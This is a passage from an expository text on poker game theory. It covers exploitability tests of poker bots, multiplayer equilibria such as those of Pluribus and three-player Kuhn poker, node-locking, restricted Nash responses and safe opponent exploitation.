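These programs could still beat people, because nobody at a table has the tester's information. The tester has the program's probabilities for every possible hand after every action. A person sees only the chosen action and sometimes the cards at showdown, and would probably need a very large number of hands to learn which turn and river hands a program treats as the same. Polaris beat professionals at limit hold'em while exploitable for 235 mbb. A weakness to unusual bet sizes is easier to find by trial and error. Against the strategy built for only pot-sized and all-in bets, the tester still won 1,849 mbb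 using only the minimum bet, three large multiples of the pot and all-in.

These results are weaker evidence about pre-flop charts than their size suggests. In the tests with the biggest wins, the tester only checked or called before the turn, so it was exploiting mistakes in later play. Those mistakes also affect the chart, because its entries depend on the values of hands that see a flop. However, these experiments didn't measure how much of the loss came from the pre-flop entries.

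### What look-ahead changed

DeepStack, which computes its strategy during play, did much better. When Moravčík and colleagues ran the local best response test on it, the test program lost more than 350 mbb per hand, which is strong evidence that DeepStack did not have the crudest weaknesses.

The test does not set an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, because it can miss much of what a best response would win. Against a player who always calls, the tester wins about 34 big blinds per hand, while the best response wins 50. Against the pot-or-all-in strategy, the tester lost heavily when limited to that strategy's own bets, although a best response with the same bets would have won.

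Provost and colleagues describe GTO Wizard AI's exploitability as close to zero, and they cite its 194-mbb win over Slumbot as the measure of its strength. The local best response won 3,763 mbb against Slumbot's 2016 version, so a match score like this cannot show how exploitable GTO Wizard AI is.

### Why good solvers disagree about single hands

Players who compare two charts often find the same hand marked "raise 70%" in one and "raise 20%" in the other. The charts may assume different bet sizes or rakes, which is the first thing to check. But solvers can also produce different charts for the same game and all be correct, because a game can have more than one equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player never bluffs with a jack in one exact solution and bluffs with it a third of the time in another.

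A player can swap one of those complete strategies for another, but can't safely swap individual cells between them. The player who never bluffs also checks every king. Someone who combined that way of playing kings with the other chart's way of playing jacks would bet only with jacks, so every bet would be a bluff.

Stopping a solver early also produces disagreements, because a large error in one cell barely affects the Nash distance. Suppose raising A5o is worth 0.05 bb more than folding, but the solver folds it 40 percent of the time. A5o is dealt about once in 110 hands, so this error loses 0.18 mbb per hand. Forty such errors would lose about 7 mbb per hand, and the solution would still meet a target of 0.6 percent of the blinds.

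For hands that really should mix, the frequencies settle even more slowly. Take the final-round game with a pot and a bet of 100 chips each. If the bettor bluffs with an extra share x of all hands and the opponent calls y too often, the bettor's average result changes by

−200 × x × y chips

When both frequencies are off by ten percentage points, the value is off by 2 chips, or 2 percent of the pot, but when they are off by one point, the error is only 0.02 chips. Making the frequencies ten times more accurate makes the value a hundred times more accurate, so a solver can have a hand's value nearly right while its frequency is still visibly wrong.

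Quintace advises students to treat a disagreement as noise when the expected values of the two actions are within a fraction of a big blind. That threshold is too large for common decisions, where small losses add up. A better test is whether the gap shrinks when the solver runs longer.

### What a simplified chart costs

Swapping actions of equal value doesn't reduce a player's expected winnings against an equilibrium opponent. The danger, as Galfond describes, is making many of these swaps in the same direction. Suppose a chart has 30 offsuit cells marked as raise half the time and fold half the time. Always raising 15 of them and always folding the other 15 keeps the number of raising hands the same, but folding all 30 removes 180 combinations, or 13.6 percent of all possible hands, from the raising range.

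In Kuhn poker, likewise, a first player who bets every king but rounds the bluffing frequency down to zero doubles the worst-case loss. The player can avoid the extra loss by also checking every king and calling less often with a queen.

PioSOLVER has a command that rounds a player's frequencies to a chosen number of steps, for example 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. It can then calculate how exploitable the rounded strategy is, so a player can measure the effect of a simplification before memorizing it. Like any Nash distance, this measurement applies only to the game modeled in the solver.

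Exploitability has rarely been measured in full-sized games. Johanson and colleagues used CFR-BR to make a strategy for limit hold'em that sorts hands into two groups and fits on a floppy disk. It would lose 218 mbb per hand (21.8 bb/100) to a perfect opponent, which is less than most of the 2010 competition programs they compared it with would lose.

Baby Tartanian8, which won the 2016 no-limit competition, simplified its mixed strategies more than most human players do. To save disk space, it used purification, which replaces each mixture with its most likely action. It still beat Slumbot by about 12 mbb per hand. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable but could not include it in their test.

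## Tables with more than two players

The guarantees and accuracy measures so far assume two players, but most published pre-flop charts are for tables of six to nine. Nash's theorem guarantees that these games also have an equilibrium. However, a player who plays an equilibrium strategy can still lose money on average, even if they play every seat equally often.

### Why the guarantee needs two players

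In a heads-up game without a rake, one player's gain is the other's loss. An opponent can't gain by leaving the equilibrium, so a player who keeps to it does no worse when the opponent leaves. With three players, neither opponent can gain by changing strategy alone, but one opponent's change can still move chips between the player and the other opponent. The equilibrium condition also doesn't cover both opponents changing at once.

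*Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create a Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agent* (Abou Risk, 2009) gives a simple example of an equilibrium strategy losing in a three-player game. Each player antes one chip and secretly chooses heads or tails. If all three match, they take their antes back. Otherwise, the two who match take theirs back and split the third. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, and each player then averages zero. But if two players always choose heads and the third still chooses at random, the third loses an ante half the time and breaks even otherwise, for an average loss of half an ante.

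No other strategy has a better worst case. A player who chooses heads with probability p loses 1 − p antes on average against two opponents who always choose heads, and p antes against two who always choose tails. One of these losses is at least half an ante, so no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss, even though the equilibrium pays zero. Von Neumann's theorem rules out a gap between the equilibrium payoff and the best guaranteed payoff only for two-player zero-sum games.

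A player's result also depends on which equilibrium the others are using. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which players simultaneously choose points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium. On a clock face, three players could stand at 12, 4 and 8, at 1, 5 and 9, or at 2, 6 and 10. But if each player follows a different one of these arrangements, they could end up crowded together at 12, 1 and 2, even though each chose a point that belongs to an equilibrium. Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, in *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*, sum up the problem as "how should you cooperate, and with whom?" and describe contests in 2009 and 2010 in which nine teams tackled it.

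### When a mistake pays somebody else

In the earlier tournament example, the prizes are $50, $30 and $20 and the stacks are 5,000, 4,900 and 100 chips. The player with 5,000 goes all-in, the player with 100 has folded, and the player with 4,900 must call or fold. The blinds are small enough to ignore.

As before, folding is worth about $40 to the caller, a winning call $50 and a losing one $20. The shover also has about $40 after a fold, but about $25 if the caller wins and $50 if the caller loses. The short stack is worth about $20, $25 and $30 in the same three cases. Compared with folding, a call changes the three players' average prizes as follows:

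| Caller's equity | Caller | Shover | Short stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$11.00 | +$2.50 | +$8.50 |
| 50% | −$5.00 | −$2.50 | +$7.50 |
| 66.7% | $0 | −$6.67 | +$6.67 |

If the caller has 50 percent equity, calling costs the caller $5 and the shover $2.50, and the short stack gains the full $7.50 without playing the hand. Any call with equity between 40 percent and two thirds costs both the caller and the shover money. In a heads-up game, the shover would have won whatever the caller lost.

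This effect also appears in tournament charts. In the forum thread *A question on the Nash equilibrium*, The Riceman (2016) describes a demonstration of the program HoldemResources Calculator. At equilibrium, the small blind shoves every hand and the big blind calls with 13.4 percent. If the big blind calls with 30 percent and the small blind keeps shoving every hand, both lose and the rest of the table gains. The small blind's best response to the wider calls is to shove only 15 percent of hands.

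The Riceman concluded that a big blind could profit by letting the small blind know about the wide calls, which is plausible, but only as a threat. As a coach replied in the thread, the new pair of ranges is not an equilibrium, because a big blind facing so few shoves would do better to call less. Such a threat doesn't help in a two-player zero-sum game, because a player who announces a strategy can't earn more than the value of the game against a best response.

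### An exact case: three-player Kuhn poker

Three-player Kuhn poker adds an ace to the jack, queen and king. Each player antes one chip and receives one card, and there is again a single bet of one chip. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) found a family of equilibria for this game. They spotted the pattern in strategies that CFR produced from different random seeds, then proved it algebraically. Other equilibria may exist outside the family.

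In every member of the family, the first player checks all four cards. The second player can check everything too, or at the other extreme can bet every ace and a quarter of the jacks and queens. The average results, in chips per 100 hands, are:

| Second player's bets after a check | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.08 | −2.08 | +4.17 |
| Every ace, a quarter of jacks and queens | −3.13 | −2.08 | +5.21 |

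The second player earns the same either way, but the choice moves about one chip per 100 hands from the first player to the third. The first player cannot recover this loss by playing differently. The second player could therefore help a friend in the third seat while still playing an equilibrium strategy. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found the same freedom in an even smaller game when the pot is large enough.

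A player can also lose chips because another player is following a different equilibrium from the family. After two checks, the third player bluffs half the time with a jack in some equilibria and half the time with a queen in others. A second player who expects bluffs with jacks may sometimes call with a queen (one time in eight in Szafron and colleagues' example). If the third player bluffs only with queens, that call always loses, because the second player holds the only queen and the bet must come from an ace. The second player then loses about one chip per 100 hands to the third.

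Szafron and colleagues identify the strategies with the best worst-case result for each seat, but they assume that the other two players also choose strategies from the same family.

### Rake as a third player

A rake creates a milder version of the problem in heads-up play. Suppose the button raises to 2.5 big blinds, the big blind calls, and there is no later betting. If the caller's hand collects 30 percent of the 5-big-blind pot on average, calling and folding are worth the same to both players without a rake. If the house takes 5 percent of the pot, the call costs the big blind 0.075 big blinds and the button 0.175.

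*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) points out that adding a dummy player turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. The dummy makes no decisions and receives whatever the other two lose between them, as the house does in a raked game.

In heads-up play, the opponent still can't gain by leaving the equilibrium, so a player who keeps to it can lose at most the extra rake. If the opponent's change raises the average rake by 0.02 big blinds per hand, the equilibrium player does at most 2 bb/100 worse than at equilibrium, which is still large next to a strong professional's win rate of 5 bb/100.

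### What a solver can still promise

With three or more players, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class where a solution always exists but there is no known fast general method for finding it. According to Brown and Sandholm, even approximating an equilibrium is hard in general, and in 2019 the best method guaranteed to find one worked only for games with a few strategies per player.

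With more than two players, CFR still drives each player's average regret towards zero. But the average strategies may not approach an equilibrium, because averaging each player's strategy separately discards information about which strategies the players used at the same time.

In the pennies game, suppose two opponents both choose heads on odd rounds and tails on even rounds. Each one's average strategy is half heads and half tails. A player who chooses at random would break even against two opponents who played that strategy independently, but these two always match, so the player loses half an ante per round on average.

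Gibson (2014), in *Regret Minimization in Games*, proved that CFR still eliminates strictly dominated plays, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do. This helps in small games, but Ganzfried and colleagues note that only a very small fraction of actions in full hold'em are dominated, so the result rules out few of the choices in a pre-flop chart.

Researchers can also test a finished set of strategies by measuring how much the player in each seat would gain by switching to a best response. If all the gains are small, the strategies are close to an equilibrium, even if the method that produced them wasn't guaranteed to find one.

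Abou Risk ran CFR for 100 million iterations on two small games, then measured how much a player could gain by switching to best responses. In three-player Kuhn poker, the gain was only about 0.0017 antes per hand, averaged over the seats. In a three-player version of Leduc hold'em with eight cards, it was 0.12 antes, about 70 times as much. CFR had come close to an equilibrium in Kuhn poker but not in Leduc hold'em, a difference no theorem would have predicted.

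The test needs a best response, which can be very hard to compute. Ganzfried notes in *Best Response Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Stochastic Games* that computing one is PSPACE-complete for games that combine hidden information with a sequence of changing situations.

### A tournament that passed the test

Ganzfried and Sandholm's all-in-or-fold charts for three players come from a tournament small enough to check. Its 13,500 chips can be divided in 946 ways, in steps of 300. For each division, they used fictitious play to solve a single hand, estimating what the players' stacks would be worth afterward. They used the results to improve the estimates and repeated the process 21 times. They also had to compute the chances of every outcome when all three players are all-in, which took a month on 16 processors.

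Some of the resulting decisions never arise in heads-up play. With equal stacks, a big blind who faces two all-ins should call with only 2.1 percent of hands, essentially a pair of jacks or better and suited ace-king. A player trying only to win chips should call with 19.7 percent.

The estimates eventually stopped changing, but that alone did not prove the strategies were an equilibrium. If the initial estimate had been $100 for each player in every unfinished tournament, which is more than first prize, almost everyone would have folded every hand to keep the tournament going, and the estimates would never have changed.

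Ganzfried and Sandholm therefore ran the deviation test in *Computing Equilibria in Multiplayer Stochastic Games of Imperfect Information*. They held two players to the computed charts and solved the whole tournament for the third, who could be in any of 2,838 combinations of stacks and seat. The best response gained at most $0.0488 of the $100 prize pool from any starting position, so the charts are very close to an equilibrium of this game.

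The test allowed the deviating player only to go all-in or fold. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjecture that the charts remain close to an equilibrium when players can also make other bets, but they have not proved it. Even though the charts passed the test, a player who follows them can still lose prize money when an opponent calls with too many hands.

### Pluribus

When Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, nobody could run such a test on the full game of six-player no-limit hold'em with normal stacks. They aimed instead to beat strong human players consistently.

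Pluribus starts from a blueprint strategy for the whole game. Six copies of the program computed it by playing each other using Monte Carlo CFR, without any human hands. The program used the same strategy for similar hands on later betting rounds, and considered between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision. The computation took eight days on a 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

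Before the flop, Pluribus normally follows this blueprint, which treats each starting hand separately. It is in effect a set of six-player pre-flop charts. If an opponent's raise is far from the sizes in the blueprint, or once the flop comes, Pluribus searches for a better strategy as it plays:

1. It works out how likely it would be to have reached this point with each hand it could hold.
2. It builds a tree of the next part of the game. Where the tree ends, each remaining player can choose among four ways to play on: the blueprint, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.
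3. It uses CFR to compute a strategy for all of its possible hands, and then acts with the hand it actually has.

Letting simulated opponents choose among four continuations discourages unbalanced play. If Pluribus bet only its best hands, for example, these opponents could switch to folding more.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In one format, five professionals from a pool of 13 played against one copy of the program and shared $50,000 according to their results. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies. The researchers used a statistical method called AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the results.

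| Format | Hands | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 10,000 over 12 days | 48 mbb per hand | 25 |
| One human, five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 mbb per hand | 15 |

Both results passed a one-sided test at the 95 percent level, the researchers' standard for showing that Pluribus was winning. The size of its advantage is much less certain. For the first format, the two-sided 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb per hand, or about −0.1 to 9.7 bb/100.

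The second format was also a rough test of whether a player could gain by deviating from Pluribus's strategy. Six copies of Pluribus that rotated seats would each average zero, so a human who replaced one of them and made a profit would have found a better strategy against the other five. Elias lost 40 mbb per hand (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20), so neither appears to have found one. But two people playing 5,000 hands each are a weak substitute for computing a best response, which revealed enormous weaknesses in two-player programs that also played well.

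Brown and Sandholm did not claim that Pluribus plays an equilibrium. They wrote that their algorithms are not guaranteed to converge to one in this game, and that it is not clear that playing an equilibrium would be wise even if a program could compute one. Brown told New Scientist that this was why the result surprised other researchers: "A lot of people didn't think that this would be possible".

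Pluribus's strategy matched conventional advice about limping. It limped early in its training but gradually stopped doing so in every seat except the small blind, where calling costs half as much. It also made donk bets far more often than professionals do. In a statement from Carnegie Mellon University, Brown said that some of its strategies "might even change the way pros play the game".

### Whether to call these charts "GTO"

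The term "game-theory-optimal" is easiest to defend for the two blinds. In a cash game without a rake, if everyone folds to the small blind, the two blinds compete for a fixed number of chips. If the full set of charts is an equilibrium, their strategies from that point on are an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and the usual guarantee for such games applies to that part of the hand. The earlier folds matter only because they slightly change which cards the blinds are likely to hold. In a tournament, the guarantee fails even here, because the players who folded still have a share in the prizes.

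Equilibrium strategies have also done well against opponents who were not playing one. Ganzfried and colleagues entered an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker against ten programs from a class project, some of which tried to model their opponents. It finished first with 2.81, and the runner-up scored 2.54. This is modest evidence because one program scored −9.56, and the others probably won much of their profit from it. In full three-player hold'em, Gibson's CFR-based programs won six of the seven competition events they entered between 2010 and 2013. Ganzfried and colleagues caution that few programs entered these competitions and that some may have been weak.

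Such results, like those of Pluribus, are good reasons to study the charts because they are evidence that self-play produces strong strategies. They do not establish that those strategies are close to an equilibrium. To show that, a vendor would have to report how much each player could gain by deviating from the strategy, and the figure would apply only to the solver's simplified game. Even GTO Wizard's 2026 tool, which supports up to nine players, simplifies the game by letting at most three reach the flop.

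Most six- to nine-player charts are therefore more accurately described as strong self-play strategies. A chart can fairly be called an approximate equilibrium if somebody has measured how much players could gain by deviating from it and found the gains small. In either case, a player who follows the chart may still lose in the long run.

The charts are still a sensible default at a full table. Another coach in The Riceman's thread points out that a player who goes all-in from an early seat can't tailor the decision to eight opponents at once.

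## When departing from equilibrium pays

Exploitative play means choosing the strategy that earns the most against particular opponents' errors. A player who can't adapt a decision to eight opponents may still be able to adapt it to one or two. Players and researchers agree that exploitative play can win more than equilibrium play, but they disagree about how often anyone knows enough about their opponents to try it.

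### The two positions

The case for sticking to the equilibrium strategy is that it requires no knowledge of the opponent. According to a column in Card Player, the strategy beats almost any other even if the opponent knows it in advance. Pluribus beat professionals without adjusting to any of them. Many players would probably gain more from learning the charts than from studying their opponents. Common amateur errors, according to an interview in Card Player, include opening too few hands from late seats and re-raising so rarely that every re-raise gives away a strong hand.

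Card Player's *Myths and Misconceptions About Game Theory and Poker Solvers Part Two* argues that players make few pure mistakes, and that big winners profit from opponents who take actions too often or too rarely. Equilibrium play can miss that profit entirely. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) built opponents for Leduc hold'em by changing the frequencies wherever an equilibrium strategy mixes actions and leaving every other decision unchanged. The most extreme of these opponents loses 1.26 big blinds per hand to a best response, but it lost only 0.018 to the equilibrium strategy, which is small enough to be luck.

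Card Player's *Head Games* adds that everyone else at the table wants the weak player's chips too, so someone who wins them slowly may not get many.

In *Don't Play Like a Solver (But Think Like a Solver)*, Galfond (2023) says he is relatively vocal about not playing GTO, although many of his peers consider it the key to success. In *Want to Win in Theory, or in Real Life?*, he still accepts a default strategy against some opponents, or on days when a player is unfocused. He objects to players who call because the hand is "supposed to call" when they might know that folding is better against that opponent.

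The disagreement is therefore about how far players can trust a read (a belief about how an opponent plays) and how much they lose if it is wrong.

### Node-locking

Players usually compute an exploitative strategy by node-locking. They fix the opponent's frequencies at one or more decisions, then run the solver, which leaves those frequencies unchanged.

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker folds every queen to a bet, instead of calling with a third of them. As long as the second player keeps doing this, the first player should bluff with every jack, and check every king because no worse hand will call a bet. The first player then wins 1/9 of a chip per hand on average instead of losing 1/18, a gain of 1/6. An equilibrium strategy would gain nothing, because its bluffs would win more but its bets with kings would win less by the same amount.

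Sklansky (2024) points out in *GT-NO* that the solver still gives the opponent equilibrium play wherever the user hasn't locked the strategy. Somebody who folds far too often before the flop probably makes mistakes after it too, but if the user locks only the pre-flop decision, the solver's opponent plays the flop expertly. The unlocked frequencies also adjust to the exploit, as if the opponent knew about the leak and were compensating.

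### A button raise against three kinds of opponent

Carter (2026), in *GTO Wizard*, applies node-locking to a tournament hand in which everyone folds to the button, who has 20 big blinds, and the big blind has posted an ante. At equilibrium, the button plays 42.5 percent of hands, going all-in with about a quarter of them and making a minimum raise to two big blinds with the rest.

The all-in hands include small pairs, some aces and suited connectors such as jack-ten. A small pair is often the best hand before the flop but often has to be folded after it, so it benefits when opponents with higher cards fold immediately. Against the minimum raise, the small blind goes all-in with 26.5 percent of hands and almost never calls, while the big blind calls with 70.5 percent.

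Carter then gives one or both blinds the profile of a "nit", who folds more and raises less than at equilibrium. The button plays more hands, and many more when both blinds are nits, but in most cases all-ins become a smaller part of the range. With a one-big-blind ante, there are 2.5 big blinds to win. A minimum raise makes an immediate profit if both blinds fold more than 44 percent of the time, whereas for an all-in they must fold more than 89 percent of the time. Nits also re-raise less, so the button sees more flops when it makes a minimum raise with a small pair.

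Card Player goes further and suggests that a good professional could profitably raise every hand from a late seat if the players still to act are tight and passive. With blinds of 300 and 600 and an ante of 600, a raise to 1,500 risks 1,500 chips to win the 1,500 already in the pot. If everyone folds a third of the time and the big blind calls otherwise, the raiser breaks even by collecting, on average, 19 percent of the 3,900-chip pot when called.

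Against blinds who call too much, an all-in works less well as a bluff but better with a strong hand. Suppose that in Carter's situation both blinds fold to an all-in 70 percent of the time at equilibrium, but only 50 percent of the time when they are loose callers. Their extra calls come with weaker hands, so the button's equity after a call rises:

| Button's hand | Equity when called, normal / loose | EV of all-in, normal | EV of all-in, loose |
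|---|---|---|---|
| Suited connector | 35% / 40% | +0.11 bb | −0.45 bb |
| Strong ace | 50% / 58% | +1.98 bb | +3.29 bb |

The suited connector should no longer go all-in. The strong ace might earn even more with a small raise, depending on how the callers play after the flop.

When players in the blinds go all-in too often, small raises lose more with hands that have to fold to an all-in. If the blinds go all-in 20 percentage points more often, a hand that would otherwise have broken even on those occasions loses another 0.4 big blinds on average. A player should either go all-in first with such a hand or fold it. With a strong hand, a player can raise small and let the blinds go all-in too often, since calling the big blind's all-in requires only 43.4 percent equity. Card Player likewise advises folding most marginal hands at a very aggressive table and playing mainly those that can continue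 against a re-raise.

### The price of a wrong read

In the Kuhn example, a first player who bluffs with every jack and checks every king bets only with jacks. An opponent who notices can call every bet with a queen or a king, and the first player then does 1/3 of a chip worse per hand than at equilibrium. If the first player has read the opponent correctly, the exploit gains 1/6 of a chip per hand, so the first player must be more than two-thirds confident in the read to be sure of gaining on average.

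Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this effect in limit hold'em. They watched existing programs play, built a model of each from its action frequencies, and computed a best response to the model within a simplified game. They then played each counter-strategy against its target and seven other programs. The results are in mbb per hand:

| Target | Counter-strategy against the target | Near-equilibrium program against the target | Counter-strategy against the other seven, on average |
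|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | +2,170 | +93 | −472 |
| A80 | +1,048 | +41 | −318 |
| PsOpti4 | +137 | +36 | −167 |

A60 and A80 were failed experiments with enormous weaknesses, yet the counter-strategy to A80 still lost 557 mbb per hand to A60. Even when two versions of one program differed only in how long the solver had run, using the counter-strategy for the wrong version cut the win from 106 to 75 mbb per hand.

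These models typically used five million observed hands, which would take a person 25,000 hours to play at 200 hands an hour. Johanson and colleagues got reasonable results from one million, which is still far more than anyone sees of a single opponent.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) estimates that confirming an opponent takes an action 28 percent of the time, rather than 10 percent, requires about 1,000 observations. The test is strict because it monitors 30 frequencies continuously and requires a clear margin before reporting an error. But 800 hands of Leduc hold'em provided only tens of observations for each kind of decision, and full hold'em has far more kinds of decision.

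Folds make this harder still, because a player doesn't see the folded hand and so can't easily tell whether the fold was a mistake. Betting more often to see how the opponent responds would produce more data but may lose chips. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much of this hidden behaviour a player can observe without giving up the guaranteed value of the game.

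The Card Player column warns that an opponent may also make mistakes on purpose to tempt a player away from equilibrium. Li and Huang tested this with a program that first played badly and then switched to a best response. A version of their agent that exploited the mistakes without limit lost an average of 1.25 chips per hand over the match.

### Restricted Nash responses

A player who only partly trusts a read can ask for the best strategy against an opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. Johanson and colleagues call this a restricted Nash response. If σ_fix is the model, the player's strategy σ₁ and the opponent's free strategy σ₂ satisfy

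σ₁ is a best response to p × σ_fix + (1 − p) × σ₂

σ₂ is a best response to σ₁

When p is 0 this is an ordinary equilibrium, and when p is 1 it is a full best response to the model. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes how to compute the strategies in between. The solver adds a random draw at the start of each hand to decide whether the opponent must follow the model. Only the opponent sees the result. The solver then finds an equilibrium of this modified game, so CFR works with little change.

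Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. A player can therefore choose how much to risk by adjusting p. In the Kuhn example, the solver's strategy switches abruptly from equilibrium play to the full exploit as p rises past 2/3. Equilibrium play is better below that value because the free opponent can call often enough to make up for the model's folds.

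Larger games offer many exploits, some of which expose a player to much less risk than others, and a restricted response can use the safest first. Li and Huang found that, with a perfect model of one Leduc hold'em opponent who called too much, setting p to 0.5 captured 46 percent of the best response's gain with only 6 percent of its exploitability. They also found that fully exploiting an opponent with small leaks can carry the most risk. The best response to their mildest opponent was exploitable for 3.01 chips per hand, more than any other strategy in the comparison.

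A player may see an opponent respond to a small raise hundreds of times and to a re-raise only twice. A single value of p for the whole game doesn't account for this difference in evidence, so Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, let p vary from one decision to another.

### Safe exploitation

A restricted response can still earn less than the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as play that guarantees at least that value on average. In a method by Ganzfried and Sandholm, a player starts with equilibrium play and tracks how much the opponent's mistakes have given away. The player may then risk up to that amount on an exploit. Only expected gains count towards the total, because chips won through luck don't show that the opponent made a mistake.

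Suppose the players in Kuhn poker always turn over their cards, and the opponent has twice bet a queen as the first player. Each bet gave away 1/6 of a chip on average, for a total of 1/3 of a chip. That is exactly enough to pay for one hand of bluffing with every jack and checking every king.

An opponent whose mistakes lose nothing against equilibrium play never adds to the amount a strictly safe player can risk on exploitation. In rock-paper-scissors, such a player can never exploit somebody who always throws paper. The same is true of the opponents that Caen and colleagues built, because they err only where the equilibrium strategy mixes between actions.

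Full no-limit hold'em adds another difficulty, because nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy to start from. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the player's own approximate strategy. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) similarly require only that exploiting an opponent doesn't make a strategy more exploitable. Both guarantees are weak if the original strategy is as exploitable as the 2016 version of Slumbot.

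### Programs that learn to adapt

The neural network in *AlphaExploitem* reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the eight hand-written opponents it had trained against and 1.16 from twelve new ones. When the researchers hid the record, those figures fell to 0.54 and 0.52, which is good evidence that the network uses it.

However, the opponents are crude. One raises 95 percent of the time with any hand, and another folds 95 percent of the time when it can. The paper has no results against opponents who adapt. It checks the program's soundness by playing it against an equilibrium strategy, and the program comes close to breaking even. This test can miss exploitable play, since a first player in Kuhn poker who bluffs with every jack would also pass it.

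StratFormer faced subtler opponents, and its results were weaker. Against twelve opponents, it earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did, but the average falls to 0.041 without the most extreme opponent. It did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of the twelve, all in the milder half. It also did worse against a separate opponent that played the equilibrium strategy. The test opponents were new to the program, but Caen and colleagues had generated them by the same method as its training opponents.

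Li and Huang's agent is the most cautious of the three. It changes strategy only after confirming an error, and it rejects any restricted response that is exploitable for more than a set budget. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, it gained an average of 0.209 chips late in 800-hand matches against 24 opponents, while a player with perfect knowledge of those opponents would have gained 1.169. Against the program that switched from mistakes to a best response, it lost 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without the budget.

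Of these three papers, only Li and Huang's measures what the agent could lose to a best-responding opponent. The check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em because the game is tiny. In full no-limit hold'em, researchers have no practical way to compute an exact best response, so the agent could not guarantee that it would stay within its budget.

Yi and Yi (2025), in *Beyond Game Theory Optimal*, set out to build an agent for full no-limit hold'em that adapts to opponents and beats equilibrium play. But they score their programs mainly on how closely the programs' play matches their own reference strategy, in randomly generated situations described only by the betting round, equity and type of shared cards. A program that correctly exploited an opponent would lose marks on this test.

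### Judging a departure from the chart

A benchmark that scores agreement with a chart can't distinguish a deliberate, profitable deviation from a mistake, because the hand history looks the same in both cases. Suppose a player on Carter's button makes a minimum raise with nine-four offsuit, which is well outside the equilibrium range. If the player knows that both blinds fold more than 44 percent of the time, the raise is better than folding. If the player has misread the chart, the raise is an error, even if the blinds happen to fold too often.

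An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by knowing what the player had seen of the opponents and how those opponents really play. A player who sees no history of the opponents can't adjust to them individually, but might still depart from the chart because most people in such games fold too much. Telling the player that the opponent follows an equilibrium strategy removes that reason too, so a raise that loses chips against that strategy is a mistake. This test measures knowledge of the chart but not the ability to recognise and exploit a weak opponent.

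## Judging human players against equilibrium

Coaches, researchers and poker sites compare people's play with equilibrium strategies in three ways. They can look up each decision in a solver and add up the EV lost. They can have the player face a near-equilibrium program and record the win rate. Or they can estimate the player's exploitability, which is how much an opponent using the best counter-strategy would win. A player can score perfectly on the first two measures and still be highly exploitable.

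### EV mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues divide errors in two-player zero-sum games into two types. An EV mistake, the "pure mistake" described earlier, is an action that equilibrium play never includes and that loses EV against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that belongs in the equilibrium mix but the player takes at the wrong rate. In Kuhn poker, folding a king is an EV mistake, and bluffing with every jack is a frequency mistake.

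Looking up decisions in a solver reveals actions that lose expected value (EV), but not actions mixed at the wrong frequencies, because all the actions in an equilibrium mix have the same EV. The win rate against a near-equilibrium program doesn't reveal frequency mistakes either, unless the program adapts to its opponent. In principle the two measures should agree, since the EV lost at each decision adds up to the player's average loss.

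A solver's evaluation of a call doesn't depend on whether the next card was lucky, so a stable estimate of how well someone plays takes far fewer hands than it would from their winnings. But the evaluation assumes the solver's bet sizes and an opponent who plays the solver's strategy. If the hands come from games against weak players, the review may count actions that made money as mistakes.

Exploitability accounts for both types of mistake. Calculating it requires the probability that the player takes each action with every hand in every situation, which a program can supply but a person can't.

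| Measure | Finds EV mistakes | Finds frequency mistakes | Main difficulty with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV lost per decision | Yes | No | Assumes an equilibrium opponent |
| Win rate against a near-equilibrium program | Yes | No | Luck |
| Exploitability | Yes | Yes | Needs the player's whole strategy |

### How many hands it takes

Suppose a player's results have a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). After N blocks of 100 hands, the standard error of the win rate is 100/√N. Reducing it to 2.5 bb/100 takes 1,600 blocks, or 160,000 hands, which is 800 hours at 200 hands an hour. Even then, a strong professional's win rate of 5 bb/100 is only two standard errors from zero.

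Heads-up no-limit results vary even more. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of about 130 big blinds (bb) per 100 hands, from a million hands between two copies of a program with 100 bb stacks. At that level, it takes about 270,000 hands to reduce the standard error to 2.5 bb per 100 hands.

In a 2015 match, four professionals beat the program Claudico by more than 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, and each of the four played for dozens of hours, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. With a standard deviation of 130 bb/100, the standard error for a match of that length is 4.6 bb/100, about half the margin.

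### Removing luck without bias

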